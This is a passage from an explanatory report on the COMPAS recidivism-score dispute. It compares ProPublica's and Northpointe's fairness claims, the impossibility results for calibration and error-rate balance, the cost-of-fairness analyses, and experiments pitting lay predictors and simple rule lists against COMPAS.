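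Flores and colleagues had a stronger case against one of ProPublica's supporting arguments. ProPublica used a Cox model to compare how strongly a high score was associated with a new arrest in each group. High-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to be arrested again as low-risk white defendants, while for Black defendants the ratio was 2.99. ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently for the two groups, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). Flores and colleagues argued that the threshold should have been stricter than usual because the sample included more than 10,000 people.

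### ProPublica's rejoinder

ProPublica's *July 2016 Archive* (2016) lists two replies to Northpointe, one for general readers and one on technical points. In both, ProPublica stood by its original conclusion.

In its general reply, ProPublica asked readers to take the defendant's point of view. COMPAS had labelled 59% of Black defendants higher risk, though only 51% were arrested again. It had labelled 35% of white defendants higher risk, though 39% were arrested again. These figures are correct, but they don't prove that the score is faulty, because the share of people whose risk is above a cutoff need not equal the share who are later arrested.

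The same reply also used the wrong denominator when it described 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" as misclassified. The 45% is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest who were rated higher risk. The share of higher-risk Black defendants who had no new arrest is 37%, the figure Northpointe used. The slip shows how easily readers can confuse the two errors. Hamilton (2019), a law-review study of the dispute, treats the choice of classification error as one of the strategies in the argument.

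ProPublica's technical reply addressed Northpointe's objections one at a time. Northpointe had objected that the analysis ignored base rates. ProPublica answered that its regression held later arrests constant and that it had also calculated likelihood ratios, which do not depend on the base rate. A likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. It was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, so a higher-risk label was stronger evidence of reoffending for white defendants than for Black defendants.

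ProPublica then drew a wrong conclusion, that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. The likelihood ratio has to multiply the odds of a new arrest before anyone sees the score:

- Black: (1,901 / 1,795) × 1.61 = 1.70, or a 63% chance
- White: (966 / 1,488) × 2.23 = 1.45, or a 59% chance

The label moved the odds further for white defendants, but they started lower and ended lower.

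ProPublica pointed out that Northpointe's preferred cutoff made the ratio of false positive rates worse. It also criticised Northpointe for using smoothed curves to show equal accuracy, since decile scores take only ten values and smoothing can hide differences at particular scores. The one error it conceded, overlapping time intervals in the records of four people out of 10,985, did not affect the results.

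Northpointe objected that ProPublica's regression ran backwards because it used later arrests to explain an earlier score, and Flores and colleagues made the same objection. ProPublica replied that it had never meant to predict arrests with that model. Its regression compares the scores of people with the same later outcome, while the one by Flores and colleagues compares the outcomes of people with the same score. The two ways of dividing the error table differ in the same way. Black defendants can therefore have higher scores than white defendants with the same outcome, even if they are arrested no less often than white defendants with the same score.

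### What if the age adjustment was wrong?

Rudin, Wang and Coker later challenged the regression in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), where they tried to work out part of the secret COMPAS formula from the Broward data.

Their method relies on the people with the least against them. According to Northpointe's guide, every input except age and age at first arrest can only raise the score. For any given age, then, the lowest possible raw score should belong to someone with no criminal history whose first arrest was the current one. On a plot of raw scores against age, these people form the lower edge of the cloud of points, and the shape of the edge reveals how the score depends on age. The guide's formula implies a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found a curve, which they approximated with straight segments:

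| Age | Change in raw general score per year of age |
|---|---|
| Up to 33 | −0.056 |
| 33 to 50 | −0.033 |
| Over 50 | −0.021 |

For the violence score, the change was −0.205 a year up to about age 22 and only −0.026 after 48.

ProPublica's regression put everyone into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). This assumes that age contributes the same amount to the scores of a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old. On the reconstructed curve, the general score falls by almost 0.9 points between ages 25 and 45, which is more than the 0.6-point width of the entire medium band in Northpointe's composite norm group.

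The error matters for race because the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. That six-year gap corresponds to a difference of about 0.34 points. If Black defendants were also younger within each of ProPublica's age groups, the model could not have attributed the resulting difference in scores to age, and would have attributed some of it to race.

It is unclear how much of the 45% this accounts for. Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression with slightly different data and again got a large coefficient for race. The obvious next step would be to run the same regression with their age curve in place of the three age groups, but the main text of their article does not report this.

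They instead subtracted the age curve from each person's general score and trained several models to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. The best model's typical error was 0.521 points without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded from these small improvements that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are known.

The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. Individual scores vary so much that even a considerable average difference between groups improves prediction only a little. By a rough calculation that assumes two groups of equal size, an improvement from 0.521 to 0.506 would be consistent with an average gap of about 0.25 points, not much less than the effect of the six years of age. Such a gap need not come from race itself, because work, schooling and drug use also go into the general score.

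Rudin and colleagues made a simpler argument about the error rates. They tested a rule that predicts a new arrest only for people aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. A rule that doesn't use race can therefore produce half the gap that ProPublica found in COMPAS. They also cite earlier work by Angelino and colleagues, in which a simple model based on age and number of priors was as unequal as COMPAS. ProPublica had adjusted for age and criminal history in its regression, which Rudin and colleagues took as an admission that a score based only on those two factors would be fair. One could equally reply that adjusting for a factor helps show where a gap comes from and doesn't imply approval of the gap.

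### Scores that looked too low

Rudin and colleagues also searched the data for miscalculated scores. They found people with long records and very low violence scores. One person with a score of 1 had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery. Another with a score of 1 had nine arrests and a prior attempted murder charge, and was later charged with kidnapping and armed sexual battery.

They argued that such scores should be impossible unless someone had entered data wrongly or left some out. With over 100 questions, an error rate of 1% would mean about one wrong answer on the average form. But they could not check any of these scores against the original questionnaires, so the errors are only suspected. Northpointe's guide also gives reason for caution, since its example of a 51-year-old with a violent past and a score of 3 shows how far age can offset a record.

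In a well-documented case elsewhere, Glenn Rodríguez found a mistake on his COMPAS form only after a parole board had turned him down. He could not show that it had changed his score, because the formula was secret. Such errors could harm a defendant of any race. The low scores that Rudin and colleagues found, though not evidence of racial bias, weaken ProPublica's use of paired cases. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, their reply to commentators, Rudin and colleagues looked up a white man whom ProPublica had presented as having three drunk-driving offences and a score of 1. The clerk's database showed two such cases, both from the same day.

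Two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, answered the 2020 article. As quoted in the reply, they called the formula in the guide a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and said that discussing how the company transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. This comes close to confirming that COMPAS does not use age linearly, which supports the criticism of ProPublica's age groups. It also means the company's published equation misled people who took it literally.

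Jackson and Mendoza also made two technical objections. The first was that when Rudin and colleagues tested whether any influence of age remained after subtracting their curve, they removed age from their models but kept age at first arrest, which is closely related to it. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none. The second was that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. Rudin and colleagues accepted this and redid part of the analysis with arrests. They found a somewhat clearer link between criminal history and the general score, which casts doubt on their earlier finding that the link was weak.

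Finally, the two employees wrote that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues replied that the people being scored do not have this access.

### What each side established

ProPublica was right in its central finding that, among Broward defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. The tables published by ProPublica's critics show the same gap. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues were also right that Black and white defendants with the same label were rearrested at similar rates, and that where the rates differed, the rate for Black defendants was usually higher. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

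ProPublica did not show that COMPAS scored people differently because they were Black, the more serious charge that many readers took from its article. Its regression used crude age groups and left out several of the main inputs to the score. Rudin and colleagues exposed the problem with the age groups but did not show that the racial difference disappears once it is fixed. To test the charge, a researcher would need the defendants' answers about work, schooling and drug use, and the weights Northpointe gave them. Even if unemployment or past arrests explained the whole difference, that would not settle whether a court should hold those things against a defendant.

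## Why can one score not meet every test of fairness?

As long as Black and white defendants have different rearrest rates, no realistic score can resolve the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe by giving warnings that are equally reliable for both groups and making errors that fall equally on both. This limit follows from arithmetic and would apply to any tool.

### The arithmetic of an error table

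Take a group in which a share p of people have a new arrest. The tool correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so true positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. It wrongly flags a share FPR of everyone else, so false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. Dividing one by the other gives the number of false positives per true positive. The positive predictive value (PPV) gives the same ratio, because a share PPV of the flagged people are true positives and the rest are false ones:

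(1 − p) × FPR / (p × (1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. If a tool has the same PPV and false negative rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ. The only exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, because both sides of the equation are then zero.

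ProPublica's counts for the two-year file fit the identity:

| | p / (1 − p) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1,901/1,795 = 1.06 | 805/1,369 = 0.59 | 1,369/1,901 = 0.72 | 44.8% |
| White defendants | 966/1,488 = 0.65 | 349/505 = 0.69 | 505/966 = 0.52 | 23.5% |
| White base rate, Black group's PPV and FNR | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 27.5% |

The last row is a hypothetical case in which COMPAS has the same PPV (63%) and false negative rate (28%) for white defendants as for Black defendants, and only the base rate differs (39% rather than 51%). The false positive rates would still be 17 points apart, compared with 21 points in the real data. The remaining differences between the groups partly cancel out. Flags were less reliable for white defendants, which alone would raise their false positive rate to 32%, but COMPAS also flagged a smaller share of the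 white defendants who were arrested again, which lowers the rate to 23.5%.

The identity takes the base rates as given, so it cannot be used to separate a difference in offending from a difference in policing. The rates in this file are also too high because of ProPublica's follow-up error. The gap is not confined to people with long records. Chouldechova found that, among defendants with no new arrest, a Black defendant's odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times a white defendant's. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the degree of the charge reduced this to 1.72 times.

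### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity needs a cutoff between low and higher risk. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered scores that are probabilities, and three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% have a new arrest, and likewise for every other score.
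- **Balance for the negative class:** people with no new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

Northpointe defended COMPAS using a form of calibration, and ProPublica's complaint concerned the two kinds of balance. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available facts allow perfect prediction.

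The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people with no new arrest, and y the average score of people with one. The average score of the whole group is then (1 − p)x + py. Calibration makes this average equal to the base rate p, and rearranging gives

(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

Suppose y is 0.6. Then x must be 0.40 in a group with a base rate of 50% and 0.27 in a group with a base rate of 40%. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so a score with y = 0.6 cannot meet them. Only x = 0 and y = 1 satisfy the equation at every base rate, and a score with those values is always right.

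The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a judge who estimates risk without software. The exception for equal base rates guarantees only that some score meets all three conditions. The obvious example is a score that is the same for everyone, which does not help a court.

### How near a score can come

Exact equality isn't necessary in practice, but Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the theorem. A score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This rules out getting arbitrarily close to meeting all three in a place like Broward, but it doesn't establish whether a gap of five percentage points is achievable.

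The identity can help with that. Suppose Black defendants had the same false negative rate as white defendants, 47.7%, and keep both groups' actual base rates. The remaining trade is between the reliability of a flag and the false positive rate:

| PPV for Black defendants | Gap from white PPV (59%) | FPR for Black defendants | Gap from white FPR (23.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0 points | 38% | 15 points |
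| 64% | 5 points | 31% | 7.5 points |
| 70% | 11 points | 23.5% | 0 points |

A five-point difference in PPV would halve the gap in false positive rates. Chouldechova also found that allowing even a small difference in PPV leaves a wide range of possible error rates, and thought it might sometimes be best to give up equal PPV. A court could do so by using a higher cutoff for Black defendants. Requiring both equal PPV and equal false positive rates would be much worse, because the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise from 28% to around 70%.

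These are combinations that the arithmetic allows. Whether a real score can reach them depends on how well it ranks people within each group.

### Men and women: the mirror case

Conversely, when a tool has equal error rates for two groups, its predictions are not equally reliable for both. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with invented figures for people on parole. Half of 1,000 women fail on parole, and the tool's false positive and false negative rates are both 40%. The men have twice as many failures, but the same number of successes and the same error rates. For women, 40% of predicted failures and 40% of predicted successes are wrong, compared with 25% and 57% for men.

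COMPAS comes close to this pattern in Broward. Downey, in *Algorithmic Fairness*, repeated the analysis of the two-year file for sex:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47.3% | 35.7% |
| False positive rate | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| False negative rate | 37.1% | 39.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| Share of low-risk people with no new arrest | 67.0% | 75.7% |

The base rates for men and women differ by about 12 points, almost the same as the difference between Black and white defendants. COMPAS treated men and women alike by the test ProPublica applied to race, but it was unfair to women by Northpointe's test. ProPublica briefly noted the problem in 2016, estimating from a survival analysis that 47.5% of women rated high risk had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of men.

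At every score, women were less likely than men to be rearrested. Downey estimates that women's scores were one to two points higher than those of men with the same actual risk. This could be because Northpointe, by default, ranks women against other women. That would tend to give both sexes similar spreads of scores even if their rearrest rates differed, and 42% of women and 47% of men in the file are labeled higher risk.

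A judge who knew that women reoffend less often than men with the same score would have a reason to discount a woman's score. Kleinberg and colleagues make this point in favour of calibration. Without it, the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, which gives the decision-maker an incentive to treat the groups differently. But making the labels equally reliable for men and women would undo the balance of errors between them. Downey calculates that equal reliability would require a cutoff of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. The false positive rate would then be 39% for men and 9% for women, and the false negative rate would be 31% for men and 74% for women.

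### One threshold for everyone

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) considered public safety as well as equality between groups. They asked which rule for detaining defendants would serve public safety best.

"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" measures the benefit of detention by the violent crimes it prevents, and sets its cost at a fixed amount c per person, in the same units. Detaining someone whose chance of violent crime is r prevents r crimes on average, so it is worthwhile when r exceeds c. With c = 0.2, a court should detain everyone whose risk is above 20% and release everyone else, regardless of race. The same reasoning applies if a jail has a fixed number of places, since filling them with the highest-risk defendants prevents the most crime.

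They then added fairness constraints, such as equal detention rates or equal false positive rates across races, and proved that the best rule under either has a separate threshold for each group. For equal detention rates, this is because the court should detain the riskiest people in each group until it reaches the required share.

The argument for equal false positive rates takes one more step. Suppose a rule detains ten people with a 10% risk of committing a violent crime and releases people of the same race with a 70% risk. If the court releases the ten, it frees nine who would have committed no violent crime. It can then detain 30 of the high-risk people, nine of whom would also have committed none. The false positive rate stays the same, but these detentions prevent 21 crimes instead of one. Any rule that detains low-risk people while releasing high-risk people of the same group can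 therefore be improved, until it detains only the people in that group above a certain level of risk and releases the rest.

To estimate the cost of these constraints, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used 3,377 Black and white defendants from the Broward data. They trained their own model to predict an arrest for violence within two years, without using race, and its AUC was slightly higher than that of COMPAS (0.75 against 0.73). Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, so the results show the effect of choosing different people, with the number in jail held constant:

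| Constraint | Detainees whom the single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

A 7% increase means 107 violent rearrests for every 100 under the single threshold. Without any constraint, the single threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who were not later arrested for violence, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

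The calculation is a limited guide to bail because it counts arrests over two years, although many cases end sooner, and treats every detention as equally harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that jailing a child's only caretaker probably harms society more than jailing someone without children, and that their measure ignores long-term effects.

They also showed that equal base rates would not usually remove the disparities. Consider two groups of 100 people and a rule that detains anyone whose risk of a new arrest is above 50%. In group A, everyone has a 30% risk. In group B, 75 people have a 20% risk and 25 have a 60% risk. Both groups have a base rate of 30%, and both sets of scores are perfectly calibrated. The rule detains nobody from group A, so its false positive rate there is zero. It detains 25 people from group B. Of the 70 people in that group who would have had no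 new arrest, 10 are detained, so the false positive rate is 14%.

The false positive rate depends on the threshold, but also on how many people are above it and how far above it they are. A court can therefore hold two groups to the same standard and still get different error rates, so a difference in error rates is poor evidence that the standards were different.

### Does fairness really cost safety?

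Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, dispute the claim that making risk models fairer leads to more crime. Society wants to prevent crime, but the models predict arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests accurately overstates Black defendants' risk of offending. A fairness constraint could then improve the model's predictions of crime even if it makes its predictions of arrests less accurate.

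The argument is sound, and it also applies to the use of a single threshold. Suppose police arrest 50% of the people who offend in one group and 40% in another. A 25% risk of arrest in the first group and a 20% risk in the second both correspond to a 50% risk of offending. A court that applied one threshold to the risk of arrest would hold the first group to a harsher standard, while thresholds of 25% for the first group and 20% for the second would treat people who are equally likely to offend alike.

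How much bias in arrest data matters depends on the offence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite estimates that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but only 12.5% of illegal drug users. Their argument is therefore strong against scores that predict arrests of any kind, as the general COMPAS score does. But Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured harm by arrests for violence, where the direction of the bias is much less certain. In the police reports that Fogliato and colleagues studied, a violent incident was more likely to end in an arrest when the offender was white. Even where the bias is known, the right correction depends on its size, and there is no reason to expect equal detention rates or equal error rates to provide that correction. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could correct too much or too little.

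Their experiment gives the argument less support than its logic does. They trained one model for accuracy and another to give Black defendants and everyone else a low-risk label at similar rates, then checked both against the corrected Broward records. Their tables use "positive" to mean low risk, so what they count as a false positive is a person with a new arrest whom the model had labelled low risk. In ordinary terms, the results for 1,244 people were:

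| | Accuracy only | Equal labelling rates |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants labelled high risk | 218 of 621 | 14 of 621 |
| Others labelled high risk | 82 of 623 | 9 of 623 |
| People wrongly labelled high risk | 90 | 3 |
| People with a new arrest labelled low risk | 231 of 441 | 421 of 441 |

The constrained model achieved parity by labelling almost everyone low risk. Someone who thinks courts detain too many people might defend that policy, but it barely differs from having no risk tool.

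A second constraint, intended to equalise error rates, had a more moderate effect. It cut the number of people labelled high risk from 431 to 219, while accuracy in predicting rearrest fell only from 76.5% to 75.9%. Wrongful high-risk labels fell from 141 to 39, but the number of rearrested people the model missed rose from 151 to 261. Error rates still differed widely between groups, with the model missing 51% of rearrested Black defendants and 72% of other rearrested defendants.

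This shows that a constraint can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. But both constrained models label far fewer people high risk than the models they replace, so the comparison mixes the effects of fairness and leniency. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoided this by holding the number of detainees constant, so their estimate is the better guide to how many more arrests for violence would result from equal treatment by these measures.

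### Which test matters morally?

The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that equal false positive rates have no direct bearing on fairness. He rejects the possibility that, if the tests conflict, all of them matter and every score is somewhat unfair.

His main example is a caving trip that is unsafe for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers can't measure height, so they exclude people with a long stride. A given stride predicts height equally well for men and women. Among people short enough to go, the rule wrongly excludes 20 of 100 women and 40 of 80 men. The false positive rates are therefore 20% and 50%, yet nobody has overestimated men's height or held men to a stricter standard. To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

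Long argues that fairness means weighing each person's interests properly when choosing the threshold. Once the threshold is right, a fair procedure needs calibrated scores, and equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient. He also considers a variation in which the state gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require Black defendants to have a higher risk score to get the money, which few people who favour the criterion would want.

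Long goes slightly too far when he says that, with calibrated scores and one threshold, the group with the higher base rate will always have the higher false positive rate. In the example with groups A and B, lowering the 20% risks to 10% would reduce group B's base rate to 22.5%, below group A's 30%, but group B's false positive rate would still be higher. His conclusion still holds, because this makes the false positive rate an even less reliable sign of how a procedure treats people.

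Brian Hedden reached a similar conclusion in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagined people who each hold a coin with a known bias, and a predictor that gives each person the exact chance that their coin will land heads. If the people are divided between two rooms, the error rates for the rooms can differ, even though no prediction could be fairer. Hedden argued that this example rules out all the common statistical criteria as requirements of fairness except calibration within groups.

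Supporters of error-rate tests argue that, among defendants who will not be arrested again, a Black defendant does not deserve a higher chance of a high-risk label than a white defendant. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), argued that equal predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about someone, while fairness usually concerns how the judge should act. She looked at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which reflects how a system trades harm to the people it flags against harm to everyone else. In Broward there were 1.5 false positives for each false negative among Black defendants (805 to 532), and 0.76 among white defendants (349 to 461). Hellman treated such a difference between groups as a reason to suspect unfairness, but did not claim that it was unfair in itself.

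That more modest position is well supported, partly because calibration can hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an official who wants to release every white defendant. In each racial group, 20% of defendants reoffend. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and a single threshold of 30% applies to everyone, yet the court can detain only Black defendants. If a fifth of Black defendants are in the 40% band, their false positive rate is 15%, while the rate for white defendants is zero. Comparing error rates would reveal a problem that a calibration check would miss. A tool can produce the same result by accident if it leaves out facts that would distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk members of one group.

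Neither statistic is therefore enough to determine whether COMPAS was fair. Long assumes that the threshold is appropriate and that the score uses the facts properly, but outsiders cannot fully check how a secret formula uses the facts. He doesn't conclude that courts used COMPAS fairly. An error-rate constraint can also hurt people it was meant to protect. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) derived the best decisions under several fairness constraints and found cases in which a constraint left certain subgroups significantly worse off.

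*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that reformers who accept the impossibility result can only pick one definition of fairness or balance several, and it calls for ways of using algorithms that avoid this dilemma. Courts have some room to do this because the theorems restrict only scores and labels, so courts can still change how they treat the people who receive them. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty, then among defendants with no new arrest, the average penalty is higher for Black defendants than for white defendants by that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With Broward's 21-point gap, the difference averages about six days if the label adds 30 days in jail, and less than half a day if it adds two. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest changes such as supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing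 them, or raising the detention threshold for everyone.

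## How well does COMPAS predict, compared with people and simple rules?

In ProPublica's two-year file, the COMPAS labels were right for about 65% of defendants. A court that assumed nobody would be arrested again would have been right for 55%. After Barenstein's correction, COMPAS is only slightly more accurate than that assumption, at 66% compared with 64%.

Part of the problem is the cutoff of 5, which labels 43% of the people in the corrected file as higher risk, although only 36% had a new arrest. Accuracy also gives equal weight to a needless detention and a missed offender, which few judges would do.

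The COMPAS labels separate people by risk better than the accuracy figures suggest. In the corrected file, 52% of people labelled higher risk had a new arrest, compared with 24% of those labelled low risk. The AUC of about 0.70 reflects the same moderate ability to rank people by risk. A court could reasonably use such a score to decide which cases need a closer look, but not to say what a particular defendant will do.

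### Why most flags for violence are wrong

The violence score looks much worse. Angwin and colleagues reported that only about one in five of the people it flagged were later charged with a violent crime.

The main reason is that violent rearrests are rare. In a random sample of 1,000 Broward defendants used in several experiments, 48% were rearrested within two years, but only 11% were rearrested for violence. Suppose a tool flags 60 of the 110 people who will be rearrested for violence and 240 of the 890 who will not. These error rates lie between the ones ProPublica found for Black and white defendants. Only 60 of the tool's 300 flags, or 20%, would be correct. With the same error rates and a base rate of 48%, about 65% would be correct.

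The estimated risk is 20% for people with this kind of flag and about 7% for people without one, compared with 11% overall, so the flag still provides some information. But a judge who took "high risk of violence" to mean "will probably be violent" would be wrong about four out of five flagged people.

### Untrained people against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicts better than people with no training. They sampled 1,000 defendants from the two-year file and recruited 400 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years, so 20 people judged each defendant.

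The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and adult and juvenile record, but not race. After each answer, participants saw whether they were right and how accurate they had been so far. They earned $1 for the task and another $5 if their accuracy exceeded 65%.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average individual participant | 62% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Pooled answers of 20 participants | 67% |
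| Logistic regression using age and number of priors | 67% |

Pooling participants' predictions improves accuracy because some of their mistakes cancel out. When Dressel and Farid told a separate group of participants each defendant's race, pooled accuracy hardly changed.

Like COMPAS, people had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants. When participants did not know the defendants' race, their pooled answers had false positive rates of 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants, compared with 40% and 25% for COMPAS. Such a gap is expected mathematically because the groups' base rates of recidivism differ.

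In the experiment, COMPAS was slightly more accurate than lay people judging alone, at 65% against 62%. This is the relevant comparison for bail because a bail judge decides alone. According to *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, several commentators have cited the experiment to argue that statistical tools are no more accurate than lay decision-makers. If that were true, a court might have no use for an expert witness on risk.

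### Did the experiment help the participants?

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argued in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018) that the experiment made the task unrealistically easy. They have no ties to Northpointe, although several work for the office that administers the federal courts.

Their main objection was that the descriptions contained almost only good predictors of rearrest. A real case file also covers family, health, housing, victims' statements and much else, some of it irrelevant or misleading. Earlier research had found that people predict violence much better when they have a checklist of relevant factors, and the descriptions worked like one.

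Holsinger and colleagues also objected to the feedback and wanted a second test, without it, on new cases. Judges rarely learn what happened to the people they released, but the participants learned the answer after each of their 50 predictions. Holsinger and colleagues added that a task called "Predicting Crime" might attract people with relevant training, and that the bonus might lead some participants to look up the best predictors online. Both points are speculation, because nobody checked the participants' backgrounds or searches.

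The political scientist Kirk Bansak raised a different problem in 2019, that counting right and wrong predictions ignores how accurate the underlying probabilities are. A forecaster who gives a defendant a 51% chance of rearrest and one who gives a 95% chance have both predicted rearrest. But a court might release the defendant under supervision in the first case and consider detention in the second, so it needs to know which probability is closer to the truth.

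In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues tested several of these objections. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 online participants, who this time gave probabilities. The bonus depended on how close each probability was to the outcome, so participants earned most, on average, by reporting what they believed. Only some received feedback, but all knew the base rate.

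For the same 1,000 Broward defendants, Lin and colleagues converted the probabilities into yes-or-no predictions at a threshold of 50%:

| | Any new arrest | New arrest for violence |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 68% | 89% |

Removing the feedback from the original task lowered participants' accuracy by only two percentage points, so feedback explains little of Dressel and Farid's result. Feedback mattered far more when participants predicted violent arrests. Without it, they greatly overestimated the risk, even though they knew how rare such arrests were.

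A forecaster who assumed that nobody would be violent would also score 89%, so COMPAS's score doesn't show that it can identify violent people. The violence column does show that people wrongly predict violence too often.

Lin and colleagues studied the effect of more information using data on the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), another risk assessment tool. Some participants saw only a few basic facts about each person, while others saw descriptions of ten risk factors, including work and substance use. The extra detail hardly changed how well participants predicted, but it helped the statistical models rank people by risk.

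In a group of 1,954 people on probation, the half that participants judged riskiest from the fuller descriptions contained 58% of those who later returned to custody. A random half would contain 50% on average. The half ranked riskiest by the LSI-R contained 74%, and the half ranked riskiest by a logistic regression contained 80%. In a second group, of 311 people under correctional supervision, the figures were 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the regression.

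These experiments support a narrower claim than Dressel and Farid's. People can match a statistical tool when a few obvious facts contain most of the useful information and the outcome occurs about half the time. They do worse when the outcome is rare or when they have to weigh many facts. But the participants were not judges, and even the longer descriptions contained only relevant facts, neatly presented. Lin and colleagues expected people to find real case files harder.

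### Two variables or four lines

Dressel and Farid also found that a regression with only age and number of priors was as accurate as COMPAS. Holsinger and colleagues' criticisms don't apply to this result. A regression with seven variables did no better than the one with two.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, reduced the prediction to rules that a person can apply without a calculator:

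1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three priors, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three priors, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

The accuracy of such lists was 66.5%, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS.

Angelino and colleagues' program, CORELS, searches for the list of rules with the lowest error rate after adding a small penalty for each rule. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, so for each unfinished list the program calculates a limit on how good any continuation could be. If that limit is worse than the best complete list found so far, the program discards all the continuations. When no lists remain to check, the best one found is provably the best of its kind for the data used to build it. More complex models could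 still be better, but random forests, which combine many decision trees, were no more accurate on these data.

An advantage of a list like this is that anyone can spot its questionable rules. It flags every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record. Angelino and colleagues warn that such lists should not be used to make policy, because they ignore how much harm different errors do and do not identify what causes reoffending.

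In its reply to Dressel and Farid, equivant objected that they had no external validation sample. This is a fair criticism of both simple models. Researchers fitted them to some Broward defendants and tested them on others, while Northpointe developed COMPAS on people elsewhere. The simple models may have benefited from local patterns that would not hold in another county. But any county that keeps such records could fit its own two-variable model at little cost. If COMPAS cannot beat that model, the county would have to justify buying it by its other uses, such as assessing needs.

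### What sets the limit?

Farič and Bratko (2025) noticed how close all these results were and ran their own comparison in *Machine bias: new experiments with COMPAS data*. They trained each model on 80% of 6,150 Black and white defendants from the Broward data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, six variables | 67.2% |
| The same, with race added | 67.1% |
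| Logistic regression, age and priors | 66.5% |
| Decision tree, age group and priors | 66.8% |

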